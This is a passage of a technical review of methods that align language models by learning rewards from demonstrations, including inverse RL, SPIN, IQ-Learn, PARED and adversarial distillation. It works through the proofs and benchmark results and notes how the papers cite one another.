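The closest competitor was self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in January 2024. It also uses only demonstrations. First, a fine-tuned model generates an answer to each prompt. The developer then applies DPO, treating the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own as the rejected one. This raises the demonstration's probability relative to that of the model's answer, with both probabilities measured against those assigned by the previous round's model. The updated model generates new answers, and the process repeats until they can't be distinguished from the demonstrations.

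Sun and van der Schaar reply that SPIN relies on the Bradley-Terry model and their discriminator doesn't. This objection is weak because critics usually object that Bradley-Terry may misdescribe human annotators, and SPIN doesn't use any. SPIN uses the formula as a loss for separating two sources of text, which is close to what Sun and van der Schaar's discriminator does. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* also reports a connection between SPIN and an IRL method.

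Their better argument is that SPIN can at best match the demonstrations, because it always treats them as the better answers, while extrapolation can go beyond them. They add that a reward model trained with demonstrations as positives and the fine-tuned model's answers as negatives, which is SPIN's set-up, did badly in their tests. But in those tests they froze the classifier and used it to choose among many answers, whereas SPIN updates the model in rounds and collects new negatives after each one.

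In the January 2025 revision, Sun and van der Schaar report that their method surpassed the demonstrations on both tasks and that SPIN did not. Their Harmless figures contradict the claim about SPIN. The demonstrations score 1.704, and SPIN scores 1.753, 1.747 and 1.769 after one, two and three rounds. Plain SFT scores 1.785, so SPIN beats the demonstrations but makes the fine-tuned model slightly worse. The demonstrations are easy to beat on this task, perhaps because GPT-4's filter blocked its answers to some of the test prompts.

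Sun and van der Schaar's method scores 1.901 when choosing between two answers, 2.171 with ten and 2.333 with fifty, whereas SPIN apparently used only one. The extra sampling could therefore account for much of the difference between the methods. One could instead draw fifty answers from the SPIN model and rank them by its implicit reward. Sun and van der Schaar report that policies optimised with their reward beat the demonstrations whichever optimisation method they used, which suggests that the gain does not come from best-of-N alone.

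SPIN has had mixed results on larger models as well. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) applied it to a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of ten. One round raised the average from 5.37 to 6.16, but a second lowered it to 3.29. The paper promotes a rival method based on IRL, which reached 6.60 after two rounds, so SPIN may have been tuned less carefully. Still, the first round shows that SPIN can improve a model considerably, which it failed to do for GPT-2.

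### Two rejections and a claim to priority

Sun and van der Schaar posted the first version of their paper on 24 May 2024. A workshop on human feedback at that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning listed it as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*. In an appendix to the revised version, they recount two rejections from main conferences.

Sun and van der Schaar say that all four reviewers of their first submission voted to accept it, but the conference rejected it for lacking sufficient comparisons with SPIN. In response, they added the SPIN discussion and results. When they resubmitted the paper, one reviewer disputed its novelty by pointing to another anonymous submission from around the same time, and the final decision named novelty as the only weakness. They then added the section on the closed-form reward. This is only their account,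 as they don't name the conferences and quote only fragments of the hostile review.

In the same appendix, Sun and van der Schaar claim that their work was the first to align language models by applying IRL to demonstration data. They name two later works that took the same approach. Wulfmeier and colleagues cited *Inverse-RLignment*, but the anonymous submission did not, even though the paper had been public for more than five months.

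The priority claim is stronger the more narrowly it is read. TextGAIL had already used adversarial imitation to train text generators in 2021, but Sun and van der Schaar set it aside because it aimed to generate text rather than align a model with human intentions. SPIN, which came out four months before their paper, does align models from demonstrations, but with an implicit reward. They can more safely claim priority for the explicit reward model, and in particular for training it on the same model's answers before and after fine-tuning.

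## Independent studies of rewards learned from demonstrations

The title of Sun's 2024 paper suggests that SFT already infers a reward from the demonstrations. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves this by showing that the SFT objective is a special case of inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), an IRL method from 2021.

### The proof

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Li and colleagues interpret the logits as soft Q-values. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. "Soft" means that the agent maximises reward plus entropy, a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so even the best policy gives every token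 some probability.

Write Q(s, a) for the logit of token a after text s, and let V(s), the value of the text so far, be the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all tokens. The softmax formula then becomes

log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The reward for a token is its Q-value minus the value of the text it leads to:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′).

IQ-Learn looks for Q-values that make the total reward of the demonstrated answers, minus the value of the prompt, as large as possible. For one answer that quantity is

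[Q(s₀, a₀) − V(s₁)] + [Q(s₁, a₁) − V(s₂)] + … − V(s₀).

The value V(s) of each text s appears once with a minus sign, and a finished answer has value zero. Subtracting V(s) from the Q-value of the token chosen at s gives that token's log-probability. These log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer, which SFT maximises.

In an example with a two-token answer and a two-token vocabulary, the demonstrated token has logit 2 at the first step and the other token has logit 1. At the second step, their logits are 3 and 1. The values at these steps are 2.31 and 3.13, so the rewards are 2 − 3.13 = −1.13 and 3 − 0 = 3. The sum of the rewards, 1.87, minus the prompt's value of 2.31 is −0.44. The model gives the two demonstrated tokens probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88, and the logarithm of their product is also −0.44.

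The algebra is correct. Besides the deterministic transitions of the token decision process, it assumes that later rewards count as much as earlier ones (no discount) and that the IRL objective does not penalize the size of the reward.

### How much the equivalence says

Any softmax policy is optimal in the soft sense for some reward, meaning that it maximises that reward plus entropy. Defining each token's reward as its log-probability gives such a reward, even for a network with random weights. A model that fits the demonstrations well therefore has an implicit reward that fits them equally well, but the existence of this reward doesn't show that training has recovered what the demonstrator was aiming at.

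SFT also doesn't determine how much reward each token gets. Adding 5 to both logits at the second step of the example leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but lowers the first token's reward to −6.13 and raises the second's to 8. Researchers call this potential-based shaping, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is unique only up to shaping. This considerably weakens their description of it as "dense" and "token-level". The policy does determine the ranking of complete answers to a prompt, which is the order of their log-probabilities.

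The fine-tuned policy is already optimal for the reward, so training it further on the same reward with the same entropy bonus cannot improve it, and any gain has to come from changing the objective.

The paper also contains a theorem that bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy divided by a constant μ, which measures the curvature of a penalty on the reward. The theorem requires this penalty to be strongly convex, meaning that μ must be positive. The equivalence with SFT uses no such penalty, so μ is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem therefore does not limit the error in a reward recovered from ordinary SFT.

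The proof of the bound also has a problem, because it assumes that the policy matches the demonstrator exactly at the optimum. Under a strongly convex penalty, the optimal reward would then be the one that minimises the penalty, regardless of the demonstrations. If the penalty is on squared size, that reward is zero everywhere and its best policy makes all answers equally likely, so the assumption would hold only for a demonstrator who writes at random. Measuring the policy's distance from the optimal policy instead of from the demonstrator repairs the bound, but the bound then gives less information about the demonstrations.

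### Training on the recovered reward

Li and colleagues tested the idea on four base models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a public dataset of model-written answers, and then had it generate new answers to the same prompts. They used REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust each token's probability according to the rewards from that token onwards.

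The reward in this test was

log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

where π_half is a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. It has the same form as Sun and van der Schaar's closed-form reward, with the checkpoint in place of the original model. The equivalence itself leads to the first term alone. Because log-probabilities are never positive, each extra token lowers the total, and a policy trained on that term learns to stop early.

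GPT-4o compared the results with plain SFT. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the win rates over SFT were:

| Base model | Full reward | Same reward, paid at the end | SPIN | Log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 55.0% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 54.7% | 48.1% |

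On two other sets of prompts, the full reward won between 57.3% and 66.8% of comparisons. Scores on MT-Bench rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points out of ten. The gains over SFT from the same demonstrations are consistent, but they were all measured by one judge model.

The last column matters most for the theory. The reward that follows from the proof made three of the four models worse than SFT on every set of prompts, and the fourth at best matched SFT. Comparing with an earlier checkpoint works, but one could have tried that without the proof. The paper's guarantee that gains on the substitute reward carry over to the true one is weak. For a 100-token answer and a largest error of 0.1 per token, the substitute reward has to rise by more than 20 to guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

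Giving the reward token by token also seems to help less than one might expect from the word "dense". On three of the models, it scored mostly one to three points higher than giving the same total at the end. The two versions of REINFORCE make the same update in expectation, since the choice of a token can't affect earlier rewards. The token-level version is less noisy, which may be why it helped so much on Mistral.

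### What a penalty on the reward adds

A year earlier, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had started from the same IRL method and kept the penalty. Their loss for each demonstrated token, in simplified notation, is

−log π(a|s) + λ · r(s, a)²,

where r is the implicit reward defined above. Setting λ to zero gives SFT, so this 2024 paper already contains the link that *Beyond Imitation* later presented as an equivalence. A positive λ also removes much of the freedom in the reward. In the two-token example, the squared rewards add up to about 10 before the shift of 5 and about 101 after it, so the loss now prefers one of two solutions that SFT treats as equal.

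The Google DeepMind team fine-tuned T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model on summarisation, grade-school mathematics and English-to-German translation. IQ-Learn performed slightly better than SFT on the tasks, and its improvement in the diversity of answers was clearer. On translation, SFT scored 32.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and IQ-Learn scored between 33.7 and 35.7 depending on λ. With very little summarisation data, SFT began to overfit but IQ-Learn did not.

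They then tested the implicit rewards by measuring how well each answer's total reward tracked its score on the task. For rewards extracted from plain SFT models, the rank correlation was between −0.05 and 0.04 on every task. For IQ-Learn it was 0.64 on one summarisation measure, 0.43 on translation and 0.17 on mathematics. This is the most direct evidence against trusting the SFT reward as a measure of answer quality. However, the IQ-Learn models in this comparison had also trained on some of their own answers. The arbitrary offset in a plain SFT model's logits can also differ from prompt to prompt, which would hide a correlation even if the model ranked the answers to each prompt well.

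The study also bears on Sun's case for online learning. Letting the model generate its own text during training raised diversity but hardly changed accuracy in a test on mathematics. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain this with a toy problem. Online training beat offline training by more than 11 percentage points when an agent could return to its path after a mistake, but the difference was much smaller when it couldn't. A language model cannot delete a wrong token, so it resembles the second case. Generating text also takes time. For the smallest T5 model, sampling a batch took 443 milliseconds, while an IQ-Learn update took 196 and an SFT update took 189.

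*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, from May 2024, looks for a reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations likely. The best policy is the one that maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Here again, the objective differs from SFT's only when the reward is limited. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the data contains only one. SFT raises that answer's probability to 100%. If the reward can be at most twice the penalty's weight, the IRL solution raises it only to 79%. The training gradient has an extra term that lowers the probability of the model's own samples, but this term averages to zero when the samples come from the current model. In practice the method uses slightly outdated samples and a nonlinear loss, so it behaves differently from SFT.

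On a seven-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT, the method raised the average over six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN, which the paper shows is a special case of the method, reached 61.02. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 37.27 to 37.69, compared with 37.35 for SPIN. These results support using the model's own answers as negative examples, but they show little difference between the new method and SPIN.

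### A reward made of readable features

The rewards so far are functions of whole neural networks, so it is hard to see what they favour. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, reduce each answer to eight numbers. Two are another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five describe the mix of topics, and the last is length. Their method, PARED, trains a logistic classifier on these numbers, their squares and their products to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is a demonstration. PARED keeps refitting the classifier to the policy's recent answers as the policy trains.

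Despite the title, the demonstrations come from models. GPT-5.1 answered each of 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data once for adults and once for children. Each audience has its own classifier.

The reward helped a little in choosing among finished answers. The classifiers ranked a demonstration above a policy answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when they picked the best of 16 answers from a 20-billion-parameter model, their choice beat a random alternative in only 58.2% of decided comparisons. Telling two sources apart is easier than ranking answers from one source, and the 16 candidates were often very similar.

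Reinforcement learning gave larger effects. The table shows win rates against each model's original version, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, excluding ties. "Evaluator's scores" means training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

| Method | Qwen 3B, no prior SFT | Qwen 3B, after SFT | Gemma 4B, no prior SFT | Gemma 4B, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | – | 79.0% | – | 50.1% |
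| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Evaluator's scores | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

PARED improved both models further after SFT, which suggests that SFT had not extracted everything useful from the demonstrations. Without SFT, PARED did worse than SFT on Qwen with 4,000 demonstrations but better with 500 (64.6% versus 57.9%). On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, PARED did better without SFT (71.7%) than after it (66.6%), so there is no general rule about whether to run SFT first.

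PARED's reward does not come from demonstrations alone, because it also uses a 27-billion-parameter model's scores for each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness. On Qwen without prior SFT, training on these scores without demonstrations did as well as PARED. On Gemma, it did far better. The demonstrations clearly helped only on Qwen after SFT, where the classifier learned from them how to weigh the features.

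It is also doubtful that the gains after SFT came from closer imitation. In all three SFT-initialised runs that Wiliński and colleagues measured, the policy's win rate rose during training while its features moved further from those of the demonstrations.

In their most useful experiment, they froze the classifier. With the fine-tuned Qwen model as the starting point, average answer length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate was only 58.1%. The readable coefficients showed that both classifiers rewarded length, which explains this result. With refitting, answers stayed near 650 tokens. Deleting the length feature from the frozen classifier worked nearly as well, with a win rate of 83.7%.

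### Adversarial training on larger models

Sun's March 2024 paper proposed adversarial training but did not test it. The closest large test is generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which Ye, Dong and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025). The demonstrator is GPT-5-Chat, whose owner releases its text but not its token probabilities. The policies are Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator is the same size as the policy and takes the full text as input. After one round of SFT on 200,000 answers, the policy and discriminator train alternately.

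GAD beat SFT on all five models. GPT-4o scored the 14-billion-parameter model at 52.1 on held-out chat prompts after GAD, against 50.6 after SFT, 50.0 before any training and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself. On three other sets of prompts, SFT left this model's scores unchanged or slightly lower, whereas GAD raised them by 1.3 to 1.7 points. Human judges also preferred GAD to SFT. However, GAD's answers were longer, at 439 tokens on the chat prompts compared with 319 after SFT, and length may account for some of the preference.

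Freezing the discriminator failed here in the same way as in PARED. After about 300 steps the policy was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the version with a retrained discriminator stayed stable for thousands of steps. Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence for retraining the discriminator when a policy optimises against it. A frozen one was adequate for Sun and van der Schaar, but their main experiments only selected among short answers.

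Ye and colleagues also compared two losses for the discriminator. With the usual classification loss, which Sun's derivation assumes, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 47.9, barely above SFT's 47.5. It scored 48.9 with a Bradley-Terry loss, which trains the discriminator to score each GPT-5 answer above the model's own. In theory both losses have the same target. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the best Bradley-Terry score is, up to a constant for each prompt, the log ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the policy's, which is the reward in Sun's reverse-KL objective. The Bradley-Terry loss's advantage must therefore come from how well the training runs.

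Because this ratio changes with every policy update, Ma and colleagues at Meta fill half of each discriminator batch with answers from earlier versions of the policy. This added 1 to 2 percentage points over GAD-style training on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Adversarial methods have been less dependable in other studies. Wulfmeier and colleagues had to start their T5 models from an SFT checkpoint and found a similar method very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2. On the 7-billion-parameter model, training the policy without initial SFT cut GAD's lead over SFT from 1.6 points to 0.5 on the chat prompts, and from 1.7 to 1.4 on the other sets. In both studies, adversarial training worked best as a second stage after SFT.

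### How these studies cite Sun

Li and colleagues cite the March 2024 paper as an example of the view that SFT only imitates, which they argue against. The citation is fair to Sun's text, though odd given his title. They draw more directly on Sun's work for the form of their own reward, which they credit to *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Alex Chan, Sun and two colleagues. They don't cite *Inverse-RLignment*, although its closed-form reward is even closer to theirs.

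Wulfmeier and colleagues give the March paper one sentence, crediting it with making the theoretical link between language modelling and imitation explicit. Their method comes from the 2021 work on IQ-Learn. Sun and van der Schaar say that Wulfmeier and colleagues cited *Inverse-RLignment*, but the study's reference list includes the March paper and not *Inverse-RLignment*.

PARED shows the clearest influence of Sun's work. Wiliński and colleagues discuss *Inverse-RLignment* at length, agree that a classifier may learn where an answer came from instead of how good it is, and carry out the repeated discriminator training that *Inverse-RLignment* left to future work. They do not cite the March paper.

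*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* appeared in the same month as *Inverse-RLignment* and cites neither of Sun's papers, so it is parallel work. The GAD paper doesn't cite them either. Its authors trace their method to generative adversarial networks, from 2014, and a 2017 adaptation of them for text.
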